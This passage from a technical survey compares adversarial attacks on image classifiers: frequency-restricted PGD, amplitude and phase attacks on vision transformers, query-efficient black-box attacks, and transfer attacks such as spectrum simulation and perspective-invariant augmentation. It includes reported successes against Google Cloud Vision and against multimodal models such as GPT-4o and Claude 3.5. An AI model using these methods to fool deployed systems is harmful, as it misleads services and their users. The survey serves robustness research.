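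Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, restricted PGD to each of the 64 patterns in an 8 by 8 DCT block and measured the remaining accuracy. They tested ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet and its smaller derivative, TinyImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network and low-frequency attacks worked best against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training made the network more robust at every frequency without causing this reversal. Maiya and colleagues found that the standard networks for these two datasets already responded mainly to the low and middle frequencies in an attack, and that adversarial training concentrated the response there. The idea that adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity from high to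 low frequencies therefore fits CIFAR-10 but doesn't hold in general.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the datasets and not just from picture size. Size could matter because one DCT pattern covers a much larger share of a CIFAR-10 picture than of an ImageNet picture, so they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and trained new networks on them. VGG-16 networks and L2 attacks gave similar results.

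Maiya and colleagues also tested how much networks depend on each frequency band during training. They removed 90% of the patterns in the lowest quarter of the spectrum from the training images, then tested the networks on unaltered images. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect on the two larger datasets. ImageNet networks seem to depend much more on low frequencies than on high ones, so an attacker has more to gain by targeting low frequencies.

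This result conflicts less than it seems to with the ImageNet heat maps, in which the standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Much of what counts as high frequency on those maps counts as low here, because the maps cover only waves with up to 31 cycles across the picture. On a 224-pixel picture, the fastest of these along one axis repeats about every 7 pixels. In an 8 by 8 DCT block, a wave of that length falls near the third-slowest pattern in each direction, which is well within Maiya and colleagues' lowest quarter.

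The single-frequency results from Maiya and colleagues are somewhat imprecise because their L-infinity attacks use the sign of the filtered gradient, which, as explained earlier, brings back other frequencies. They acknowledge this and note that their L2 attacks stay within the chosen band.

### Training against one band at a time

For each dataset, Maiya and colleagues also trained 64 networks, each against attacks on a different DCT pattern, and then attacked every network at all 64. Each network was robust to attacks at the frequency it was trained against, even when that frequency was low. This partly answers Sharma and colleagues' question by showing that low-frequency robustness is achievable at these budgets, at least against an attack restricted to a known frequency. Networks trained against middle or high frequencies resisted a wider range of attacks than those trained against low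 ones.

Maiya and colleagues' low-frequency result agrees with Yin and colleagues' findings, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on fog-like noise, it became more robust to low-frequency waves but handled real fog worse.

A further test mixed the two halves of the spectrum during training:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}})$$

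One gradient contains only the lower half of the DCT patterns and the other only the upper half, α is the step length, and λ sets the weight on low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a larger λ generally made the network more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as λ increased, as expected if high frequencies matter more there. Robustness also fell on ImageNet at λ = 0.9, perhaps because training neglected the middle frequencies.

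Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar change on CIFAR-10 by swapping frequencies between ordinary images and their adversarial versions. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the adversarial version's middle and high frequencies in a standard ResNet-18, but from its low and middle frequencies in an adversarially trained one.

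### Amplitude and phase attacks on transformers

Pixel-norm attacks often put more high-frequency energy into a picture than it naturally has, which may make convolutional networks look worse than transformers. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore built an attack that can change either the pixels or the Fourier amplitudes and phases:

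$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{(M \odot \delta_{\text{amp}})\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

M contains the picture's amplitudes, and φ contains its phases. The amplitude attack multiplies the strength of each wave, the phase attack shifts each wave's position, and the pixel attack adds a change to the pixel values, as usual. For example, in the earlier row (5, 3, 5, 3), doubling the alternating wave's amplitude gives (6, 2, 6, 2), while shifting its phase by 180 degrees gives (3, 5, 3, 5).

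The attack minimises λ times the L2 size of the change minus the cross-entropy loss, so a smaller λ allows a stronger attack. Because the three attacks have different parameters, Kim and colleagues compare them by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared change})$$

A root-mean-square change of 8/255 gives about 30 decibels, and a smaller change gives a higher value.

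The pixel attack was strongest against ResNet50 and ResNet152, while the phase attack was strongest against two vision transformers and a Swin transformer. DeiT-S, a transformer trained partly on a convolutional network's outputs, was most vulnerable to the pixel attack. A version trained without those outputs was more vulnerable to the phase attack, so training method can matter as much as architecture.

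When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers resisted the pixel attack at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to the amplitude and phase attacks. This pattern disappeared above about 45 to 50 decibels, where few attacks succeeded. The ranking of the models could therefore depend on the attack strength at which they are compared.

Kim and colleagues also found that the phase attack mostly changed high frequencies for ResNet50 and low frequencies for the other models. The low-frequency results partly reflect how the attack works. Turning a wave's phase by 30 degrees changes it by about half its amplitude, so the same turn changes a wave of amplitude 10 a hundred times more than one of amplitude 0.1. Natural images have their strongest waves at low frequencies, so phase changes tend to have the most effect there. ResNet50's high-frequency result goes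 against this tendency, which makes it better evidence of a real difference between the networks.

Restricting the phase attack to one frequency band gave a similar contrast. For ViT-B, attacking only the highest frequencies was the least effective option, and attacking all frequencies was the most effective. For ResNet50, attacking only the highest frequencies worked better than attacking all frequencies. As with the DCT masks, the unrestricted attack can make every change the restricted one can, so the ResNet50 result shows that the restricted search is easier, not that low-frequency changes are harmless.

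### Filtering the adversarial pictures

Chen and colleagues compared convolutional networks with transformers by filtering finished adversarial examples. They started with only the lowest frequencies of each image, then added higher ones, measuring accuracy at each step. They tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on CIFAR-10, mainly with PGD at 8/255. They repeated the tests on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

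Convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on adversarial and ordinary images when given only the lowest frequencies. As higher frequencies were restored, their accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to 0%. Transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on ordinary ones at low and middle frequencies, before their accuracy on adversarial images also fell to 0%. The low-frequency part of an attack therefore did more damage to transformers, in line with Kim and colleagues' results.

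The small gap for convolutional networks is harder to interpret. A network labels heavily blurred pictures poorly even without an attack, so an attack can't lower accuracy much when only the lowest frequencies remain. The test also filters examples made for an unfiltered network, so it shows which part of an existing attack does the damage. An attacker who knew about the filter could put the whole change into the frequencies that pass through it. Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks, but a peak of 40% against an attacker who hasn't adapted to the filter only weakly supports this.

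Their plots of the average spectra have a similar problem to the relative-change measure. They show the logarithm of the adversarial amplitude minus that of the natural amplitude, which is the logarithm of their ratio. Adding 0.1 to an amplitude of 10 therefore gives about 0.01, while adding 0.1 to an amplitude of 0.1 gives about 0.69. The filtering and swapping tests are better evidence because they don't depend on this ratio.

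The first layers of a convolutional network also affect its robustness. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced these layers with a fixed 8 by 8 DCT. On CIFAR-10, with a very small per-pixel perturbation limit of 0.003, this raised DenseNet accuracy under PGD from 19.6% to 58.4%, but ResNet18 accuracy only from 60.8% to 62.7%. They attribute the gain to better use of low frequencies.

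When Liao and colleagues applied the same limit of 0.003 to changes in DCT weights rather than pixels, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the ordinary ResNet18 and 17.5% for the modified one. But this allowed pixels to change by up to 0.122, about 40 times the pixel limit, so the much lower accuracy doesn't show that networks are more vulnerable in the frequency domain.

### Dataset, architecture and training

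Maiya and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence for the effect of the dataset, because they used the same architecture on all three datasets and also tested smaller images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) partly supports their result. It measured the spectra of PGD perturbations and found that a standard vision transformer on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. However, the ImageNet transformer still relied more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet models compared, one of which was adversarially trained. The analysis rescales each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so it compares the shapes of the spectra, not how vulnerable the networks are.

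The dataset alone doesn't determine which frequencies a network is most vulnerable to. Kim and colleagues found that ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, was most easily fooled at high frequencies, whereas Maiya and colleagues found that ImageNet ResNets respond mainly to low and middle frequencies. The results differ possibly because Kim and colleagues looked for small changes in phase, while Maiya and colleagues used up a fixed pixel budget. Neither group tested the other's attack, so the disagreement is unresolved.

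The evidence on architecture is less clear. Kim and colleagues' main transformers had been trained on a larger dataset than the ResNets, although comparisons on the same dataset gave similar trends. The DeiT-S results also show that training can make a transformer behave more like a convolutional network. Several kinds of test show that adversarial training removes the high-frequency weakness on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it helped at every frequency in Maiya and colleagues' tests but hardly at all at low frequencies in Sharma and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different training methods, and Sharma and colleagues allowed changes four times as large.

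Sensitivity results also depend on the method. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes studies that add Fourier noise, filter out frequencies, measure the distance to the decision boundary along each DCT pattern, or test accuracy on images reduced to one frequency band. Removing a frequency tests whether the network relies on it, while adding one tests whether it disrupts the network's predictions. The results can differ, since a network may ignore a frequency that is weak in natural images yet fail when an attacker greatly amplifies it.

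*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) reports a strong cosine similarity between an image's high-frequency response and the vulnerability that different models share. But an attacker seldom has to find the weakest frequency band. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a test of vision-language models, PGD succeeded in 79% of cases when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high ones.

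## How do these methods help against a model the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker without a model's weights can either query the model or build adversarial examples on another network and rely on transfer. Restricting the search to low frequencies cut the median number of queries by 44% in one attack and 72% in another. In a 2026 comparison, averaging gradients over copies of a picture with altered frequencies or moved content roughly doubled the transfer rate. Most of these attacks still limit the final change to the picture with a pixel norm. They use frequency or movement only to find a better pixel change, so their success rates don't measure how sensitive the target is to rotation or to a frequency band.

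### Why a smaller search saves queries

Rotation and shift need so few numbers that ten random tries already do much damage. A change to the pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour picture involves 150,528 numbers. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by adding small random noise patterns η₁, …, η_q to the picture and weighting each by how much it changes the loss:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big(L(x+\eta_i)-L(x)\big)\,\eta_i$$

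where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the loss is nearly linear over such small distances, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d/q}}$$

where d is the number of values searched. With 100 noise patterns and all 150,528 values, the similarity is only 0.026.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) draws the noise from low DCT frequencies instead. Keeping the lowest eighth in each direction leaves 28 by 28 frequencies per colour channel, or 2,352 in total, one sixty-fourth of the original number. Again using 100 noise patterns, the similarity rises to 0.20.

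However, the 0.20 is the similarity to only the low-frequency part of the gradient. If the gradient's energy were spread evenly over all frequencies, this part would hold 1/64 of the energy and have an eighth of the gradient's length. The similarity to the whole gradient would then be 0.20/8, or 0.025, and the attacker would gain nothing. Searching fewer frequencies saves queries only if those frequencies affect the loss more, on average, than the ones left out.

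For the ImageNet ResNet-50 that Guo and colleagues tested, they do. Random noise of a given L2 size changed the most labels when it was confined to about the lowest eighth of frequencies, and the fewest when it covered all of them. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, with full access to the model, inside smaller and smaller sets of frequencies:

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Values searched | Success rate | Mean squared change |
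|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

When limited to the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction, or 1.6% of the patterns, the attack still fooled the network on every picture, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large. If the decision boundary were flat and the attack always found the smallest change, those patterns would hold about 40% of the gradient's energy. The real share may differ, but it is probably far above 1.6%.

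### Low-frequency versions of two query attacks

The boundary attack needs only the model's label. It starts from a picture that the model already mislabels, such as random noise, and brings it closer to the original:

1. Add random noise to the current picture, then rescale the result so that it is no further from the original than before.
2. Move it slightly towards the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new picture if the label is still wrong, and discard it otherwise.

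Every discarded picture uses up a query. Guo and colleagues replaced the noise in the first step with low-frequency noise, which is more likely to keep the picture misclassified. The best range of frequencies differs between pictures, so they ran several searches at once, using the lowest 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32 of the frequencies in each direction, and dropped the less successful half of the searches every 500 steps.

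The test of both versions used 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a limit of 30,000 queries. An attack counted as successful once the mean squared change fell below 0.001, a root-mean-square change of about 8/255. Successful attacks took a median of 4,020 queries with the original version and 1,128 with the low-frequency one.

Part of this saving comes from making fewer queries per round rather than from using low frequencies. The original version queries the model twice in each round, once after adding noise and once after moving towards the original image. Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the noise step, which let them drop one of the two queries. This could account for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of 1.8 for the low frequencies and the other changes.

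The second attack, based on natural evolution strategies (NES), uses the model's loss to estimate the gradient much as in the formula above. Guo and colleagues kept the lowest half of the frequencies in each direction, leaving a quarter of the values to search. The attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label while changing each pixel value by at most 0.03. The median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, again a factor of 1.8, and the success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. According to the similarity formula, searching a quarter of the values can reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of about four.

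Low-frequency noise made a larger difference when the model first compressed each picture as a JPEG or reduced it to 3 bits per colour value. The original boundary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version used no information about which defence was in place, and it reduced the average mean squared change to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. Like the filters discussed earlier, these defences leave low-frequency changes largely intact.

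Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, an online service that lists what a picture contains. They changed its top answer for a picture of a dog from "dog breed" to "close-up", and the change to the picture was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The original attack had not found a small enough change after 8,000. The method worked on a commercial service in 2018, but a few example pictures are not enough to establish a success rate.

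### Using the shape of the boundary

GeoDA also works with labels alone, and treats the decision boundary near an image as nearly flat. If the boundary is flat, the shortest way to cross it is along its normal, the direction at right angles to it. The attacker can estimate the normal as follows:

1. Find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the original picture and a mislabelled one.
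2. Add small random noise patterns to that point and query the model for each.
3. Add up the patterns that give a wrong label and subtract those that give the right one.
4. Starting from the original picture, move in the resulting direction until the label changes, and repeat from the new boundary point.

For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, and its label becomes wrong once 3a + 4b exceeds 5, where a and b are the changes to the pixels. The boundary point nearest the original is (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 1. The attacker starts from the boundary point (1.67, 0) and tries small steps in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first three give a wrong label and the last gives the right one, so the estimate is (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3). Moving from the original in this direction reaches the boundary at (0.33, 1). Using four labels for the estimate,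 the attacker has reduced the distance from 1.67 to 1.05, which is about 5% above the minimum.

With thousands of pixels, an attacker would learn almost nothing about the boundary's normal from four labels, so this approach also benefits from searching fewer dimensions. A strongly curved boundary would also cause problems, because a normal measured at one point would be a poor guide to the nearest point elsewhere on the boundary.

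Triangle Attack does not estimate the normal. It uses the triangle formed by the original picture, the current adversarial example and a candidate for the next one. The attacker picks a random low-frequency direction, which together with the line from the original to the current example defines a plane, and chooses the candidate within this plane. If D is the current distance from the original, the law of sines gives the new distance as

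$$D' = D\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha}$$

where β is the angle at the original picture and α the angle at the candidate. With D = 10, β = 30° and α = 90°, the new distance is 8.7. With α = 75° it is still 10, so the attacker would waste a query. The candidate is closer only if 2α + β is more than 180°.

The attacker can therefore calculate whether a candidate would be an improvement before querying the model, and needs the query only to check that the model still mislabels it. If the model labels it correctly, the attacker tries another angle or direction. Larger angles bring the candidate closer to the original but make a correct label more likely.

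### Why adversarial examples fail to transfer

An attacker who relies on transfer builds the example on another network, called the surrogate, without querying the target model. An attack that fools the surrogate more often can fool other models less often. In a benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one FGSM step on a ResNet-50 fooled that network on 49.2% of pictures and a vision transformer on 11.9%. Ten smaller steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but the transformer on only 7.5%, because the longer search fitted the change to details of the surrogate that the transformer doesn't share.

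MI-FGSM, the usual starting point for transfer attacks, reduces this problem by keeping a running total of past gradients, which steadies the direction of the steps. The methods below go further and replace each gradient with an average over N altered copies of the current picture:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(T_j(x),\,y\big)$$

Each T_j is a random alteration, such as a shift or a change of frequencies. After computing the average, the attacker discards the altered copies, changes the original picture by a small step and clips the total change in each pixel to a fixed limit, usually 16/255. The attacker never runs the target model on the shifted or filtered copies.

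### Spectrum simulation

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, start from the observation that different networks respond to different frequencies in the same picture. They try to imitate this variety with a single surrogate by randomising the frequencies of its input:

$$T(x) = \text{IDCT}\big(M\odot\text{DCT}(x+\xi)\big)$$

Here ξ is random noise with a standard deviation of 16/255, and each entry of M is a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. For example, ignoring the noise, multipliers of 1.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 change DCT weights of 8, 2, 1 and 0.5 to 9.6, 1.2, 1.4 and 0.45 in the copy. At each of ten steps, the attack averages the gradients from 20 such copies.

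By the chain rule, the same multipliers also scale the DCT weights of each copy's gradient. The multipliers average 1, so if the score were linear, averaging the gradients over many copies would return the original gradient. Any benefit must come from the network's non-linearity, which makes its gradient slightly different at each copy. Averaging reinforces directions that raise the loss for most copies and partly cancels those that raise it for only a few.

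Long and colleagues built examples on Inception-v3 and tested them on five other ordinary ImageNet networks. MI-FGSM fooled these networks on 45.4% of pictures on average, and the version with spectrum simulation fooled them on 83.9%. The best of the other methods in the comparison reached 78.3%. Part of the gain over MI-FGSM comes from extra computation, because the version with spectrum simulation computes 20 gradients per step instead of one. Changing the frequencies also contributes, since average success fell for every surrogate when they applied the same noise and random multipliers directly to the pixels. For Inception-v3, it fell by 15 points.

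Their highest figure, an average of 95.4% on nine defended models, comes from examples built on four networks together, with several other transfer methods added. The best competing combination used the same four networks and scored 5.6 points lower.

### Moving the copies

Other transfer attacks move the content of the copies. Real networks react to shifts, partly because of aliasing, and another network may react differently from the surrogate. Averaging the gradients of shifted copies removes the part that depends on exact position. If the surrogate ignored shifts completely, its gradient would move with the image, so the copies' gradients would be identical once shifted back, and averaging them would change nothing.

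The translation-invariant method computes one gradient and blurs it instead of shifting the picture many times. This assumes that a small shift would leave the gradient pattern the same. As in SmoothFool, the blur weakens high frequencies, so this geometric method acts as a low-pass filter.

Its results in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues resemble those of low-frequency attacks. It succeeded more often than MI-FGSM against DiffPure, a defence that cleans pictures with a generative model (32.3% versus 13.3%), but less often against an undefended Swin transformer (19.0% versus 28.1%).

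Later methods move parts of the picture separately. Block shuffle and rotation cuts the picture into blocks, puts them in random order and rotates them. The structure-invariant attack applies a different random alteration to each block. DeCoWA bends each copy with a constrained elastic warp. It uses the warps only to compute gradients for a pixel change, so unlike stAdv, it does not need a warp that fools the classifier.

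### Which gains survive a common test

Transfer rates from different papers are hard to compare, because surrogates, targets and baselines differ. Wang and colleagues therefore tested more than a hundred methods under shared settings. For most untargeted attacks, they used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The targets were the surrogate itself, seven other ordinary networks and five defences. The published averages include the surrogate, so the last column below leaves it out:

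| Method | Alteration of the copies | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network | Average of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 14.5% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| Translation-invariant | Shifts, approximated by a blur | 15.3% | 41.7% | 33.9% |
| Diverse inputs | Random resizing and padding | 27.5% | 41.4% | 45.6% |
| DEM | Resizing by several factors | 48.2% | 45.5% | 65.5% |
| Spectrum simulation | Random DCT weights | 50.7% | 46.0% | 66.3% |
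| Structure-invariant | Different changes to each block | 50.0% | 44.0% | 68.8% |
| Block shuffle and rotation | Moved and turned blocks | 54.3% | 44.8% | 71.9% |
| DeCoWA | Elastic warps | 59.8% | 50.5% | 72.9% |
| OPS | Many alterations and random noise | 90.6% | 60.9% | 90.4% |

Spectrum simulation keeps its large gain over MI-FGSM in this test. It also beats Admix, the strongest competitor in Long and colleagues' tests on defended models, by about 13 points. But it leads DEM, an older resizing method that Long and colleagues did not compare it with, by less than one point, and with 1,000 pictures a gap that small could easily be chance. Randomising frequencies therefore works, but this benchmark provides no evidence that it works better than careful resizing. A newer method that mixes in high frequencies from other pictures also scores about the same as DEM.

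Block shuffling and elastic warps keep a lead of six to seven points over DEM, and which of them is better depends on the target. Block shuffling fooled a Swin transformer on 84.7% of pictures, compared with 75.6% for DeCoWA, which uses elastic warps. Against the DiffPure defense, DeCoWA succeeded on 41.3% of pictures and block shuffling on 32.4%.

The figures for the adversarially trained network seem inflated because the benchmark counts every wrong label, including labels that were wrong before the attack. Ten plain FGSM steps, which transfer poorly to every other target, still score 39.7% on this network. The network probably makes most of these errors without any attack, so spectrum simulation may cause only about six percentage points of its 46.0%.

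OPS performs far better than the other methods, but it also uses much more computation. Its standard settings use 200 altered copies per step, ten times as many as spectrum simulation. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that papers report how much computation each attack uses. They also advise researchers to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, since rounding the pixel values can weaken an attack. They recommend newer ResNet weights as well, because these are more robust. Several published attacks did worse than older ones under the same settings, which Wang and colleagues attribute to weak baselines in the original comparisons.

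Transfer is much harder when the attacker has to produce one particular wrong label. Even with 300 steps, DeCoWA and block shuffling succeeded on about 17% of pictures on average across the 12 target networks, and on almost none for the adversarially trained network. A method designed for this task reached about 15% by drawing the picture onto random three-dimensional objects, seen from random viewpoints, before computing each gradient.

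### Changing the perspective

Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, alter the copies as if the camera had photographed a flat print of the picture from another angle. A perspective change takes a point (u, v) to

$$u' = \frac{au+bv+c}{gu+hv+1}, \qquad v' = \frac{du+ev+f}{gu+hv+1}$$

The denominators make distant parts look smaller. For example, if u' = u/(1 + 0.005u), points at 0, 100 and 200 move to 0, 67 and 100, so the segment from 100 to 200 ends up half as long as the segment from 0 to 100. Straight lines stay straight. When g and h are zero, the formula covers shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing.

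The attack, called PIA, chooses the eight numbers by moving the four corners of the picture. Each corner moves by up to 30% of the width and height, or about 90 pixels in a 299-by-299 picture. The four corners have two coordinates each, which gives eight equations that determine the eight numbers.

If PIA always moved the four corners independently, it would almost never produce a simple shift or a change without perspective. It therefore moves them independently in only 40% of copies. In another 30%, it moves three corners and places the fourth to complete a parallelogram. In 20%, it sets two opposite corners and completes the rectangle, and in the last 10% it only shifts the picture. It averages the gradients of 20 copies at each of ten steps and keeps the final change within 16/255. Liang and colleagues say that the viewpoint is only a motivation and that the perspective change is a digital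 step in the computation.

With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PIA fooled seven other undefended networks on an average of 80.5% of pictures. SID, a 2025 method that resizes and repositions the picture and blends parts of it, reached 79.7%. DeCoWA and block shuffling both reached about 74%, and structure-invariant attack reached 72.6%. These rates are higher than those in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, partly because none of the seven networks has defences. The three older methods rank in the same order in both studies, which makes that ranking more credible.

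PIA leads the older methods by about seven to eight points, while repeated runs varied by less than one point for every target network. Its lead over SID is much weaker, shrinking to about 0.1 points with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, where SID did slightly better on three of the four transformers. PIA is faster, though, taking 0.74 seconds per picture compared with 1.22 for SID. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes neither method, so this comparison still lacks an independent test.

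Liang and colleagues also measured how much each kind of movement contributes. The table gives the average success rate on the same seven networks:

| Copies used for the gradient | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (MI-FGSM) | 42.3% |
| Shifts only | 69.9% |
| Four free corners, perspective removed | 73.7% |
| Four free corners | 77.9% |
| PIA's mixture | 80.5% |

Shifts alone provide about 28 of the 38 points that PIA gains over MI-FGSM. PIA scores about four points higher with perspective than without it. Another table in the paper gives a much lower average, equivalent to 58.0% on these seven networks, for a combination labelled momentum plus PIA. Liang and colleagues do not explain the difference. That version may have used fewer copies, in which case much of the gain comes from averaging over copies.

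More flexible movements did not do better. Against ConViT, a transformer that was hard to fool, copies with four free corners had a success rate of 49.3%, compared with 37.5% for a smooth warp controlled by nine points and 23.0% for an elastic warp. Liang and colleagues suspect that bending straight lines makes the gradients less reliable. But DeCoWA, which also uses elastic warps, reached 41.1% on the same network, so how an attacker limits the warp seems to matter as much as its flexibility.

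OPS again did best in their tests, scoring 92.2% on the seven networks. Adding perspective changes to its set of alterations raised this to 93.3%. It took 6.3 seconds per picture, more than eight times as long as PIA.

Liang and colleagues also showed 100 of the altered pictures to three multimodal models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL) and asked each to name the main object. The models failed in 69% of answers for PIA and 66% for SID, a difference of nine answers out of 300. The paper gives no failure rate for the unaltered pictures. ImageNet labels are often specific, such as a breed of dog, so a model that answered "a dog" might have counted as fooled even without an attack.

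## How do these attacks compare with pixel-norm attacks?

Rotation angles and pixel budgets have no common scale, so any comparison holds only for particular budgets and networks. At common budgets, pixel-norm attacks do slightly more damage to undefended networks. Tramèr and Boneh tested both kinds of attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network, using 1,000 test images. Pixel changes of up to 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0.0%, while rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels reduced it to 5.9%. Adversarial training can reverse this order, because training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against the other.

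### Why no exchange rate exists

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on each kind of attack and on both together. In the joint training, they used whichever attack raised the loss more for each picture. Accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | No attack | Pixel changes | Rotation and shift | Stronger attack for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
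| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Rotation and shift do far more damage than the pixel attack on the network trained against pixel changes, but far less on the network trained against rotation and shift. A pixel budget that did as much damage as 30 degrees of rotation on one of these networks would therefore do a very different amount on the other.

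Pixel distance can't be used to convert between geometric and pixel-norm budgets, because the same movement changes a striped picture much more than a smooth one. Two geometric budgets can also limit different things. A budget for rotation and shift limits how far the whole picture moves, but stAdv's smoothness penalty doesn't. A frequency band limits which changes an attacker may make but not how large they are, so it always needs a separate size limit.

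### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same network and images for every attack. With the same limits on rotation and shift, Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network kept 2.80% accuracy under attack, while Tramèr and Boneh's kept 5.9%. When results come from different papers, a difference between networks can therefore look like a difference between attacks.

Researchers also need to state the budget, because it can change which attack looks stronger. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small PGD-trained ResNets had 46.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

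Tests with people could make budgets more comparable. Researchers could find the rotation angle and the pixel limit at which equally many viewers notice a change, or equally many name the wrong object. The two tests would give different budgets, since a 30-degree tilt is obvious but seldom hides what a picture shows. In the original stAdv study, people instead chose which of two pictures looked more realistic.

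A fair comparison also requires running each attack with its strongest known search. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over rotations and shifts, the standard CIFAR-10 network was 2.80% accurate and the L-infinity-trained one 6.02%, so the training helped slightly. With gradient search, the accuracies were 62.69% and 33.24%, which makes the training look harmful. This happened because gradient search missed far more failures on the standard network.

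Pixel-norm attacks can fail too. Tramèr and Boneh found that an MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 had learned filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.2 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.5 does. An L2 attacker can raise a few pixels that far but can't use the gradient to choose them. The network looked robust to gradient-based L2 attacks, but its accuracy fell to 11.3% when Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that use only the network's predicted label.

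Random restarts can also lower measured accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that Tramèr and Boneh mention no restarts, and suggests that using them could reduce their reported accuracy for networks trained against several pixel norms. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, so the criticism may concern an earlier version.

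A fair comparison also requires attacking the defended network directly. stAdv's success rates on adversarially trained networks came from examples made using ordinary networks, so they don't show how well a direct attack would work.

### From accuracy to success rate

Studies of rotation usually report robust accuracy, while studies of warps usually report success rates. If A₀ is the accuracy without an attack and A₁ the accuracy under attack, the success rate on originally correct pictures is

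$$S = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

Engstrom and colleagues' grid search lowered accuracy from 92.62% to 2.80% on CIFAR-10, a success rate of 97.0%. It lowered accuracy from 75.96% to 31.42% on ImageNet (a 58.6% success rate) and from 99.31% to 26.02% on MNIST (73.8%).

The formula is exact when the search includes the unchanged picture. Any picture the network already mislabels then counts as an error under attack, so every picture that survives the attack must have been labeled correctly before it. The grid should meet this condition, because five equally spaced shifts from −3 to 3 pixels include zero, as do 31 equally spaced angles from −30 to 30 degrees.

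Random search usually leaves out the unchanged picture, and moving a picture can correct an error by chance, so dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy can understate the success rate. One of Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 networks labelled 91.34% of unmoved CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 92.35% of randomly moved ones, which would give an impossible success rate of −1.1%. For ten random draws against the standard network, the formula gives 78.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 86.2% if the network correctly labelled, in all ten draws, every picture it had first mislabelled.

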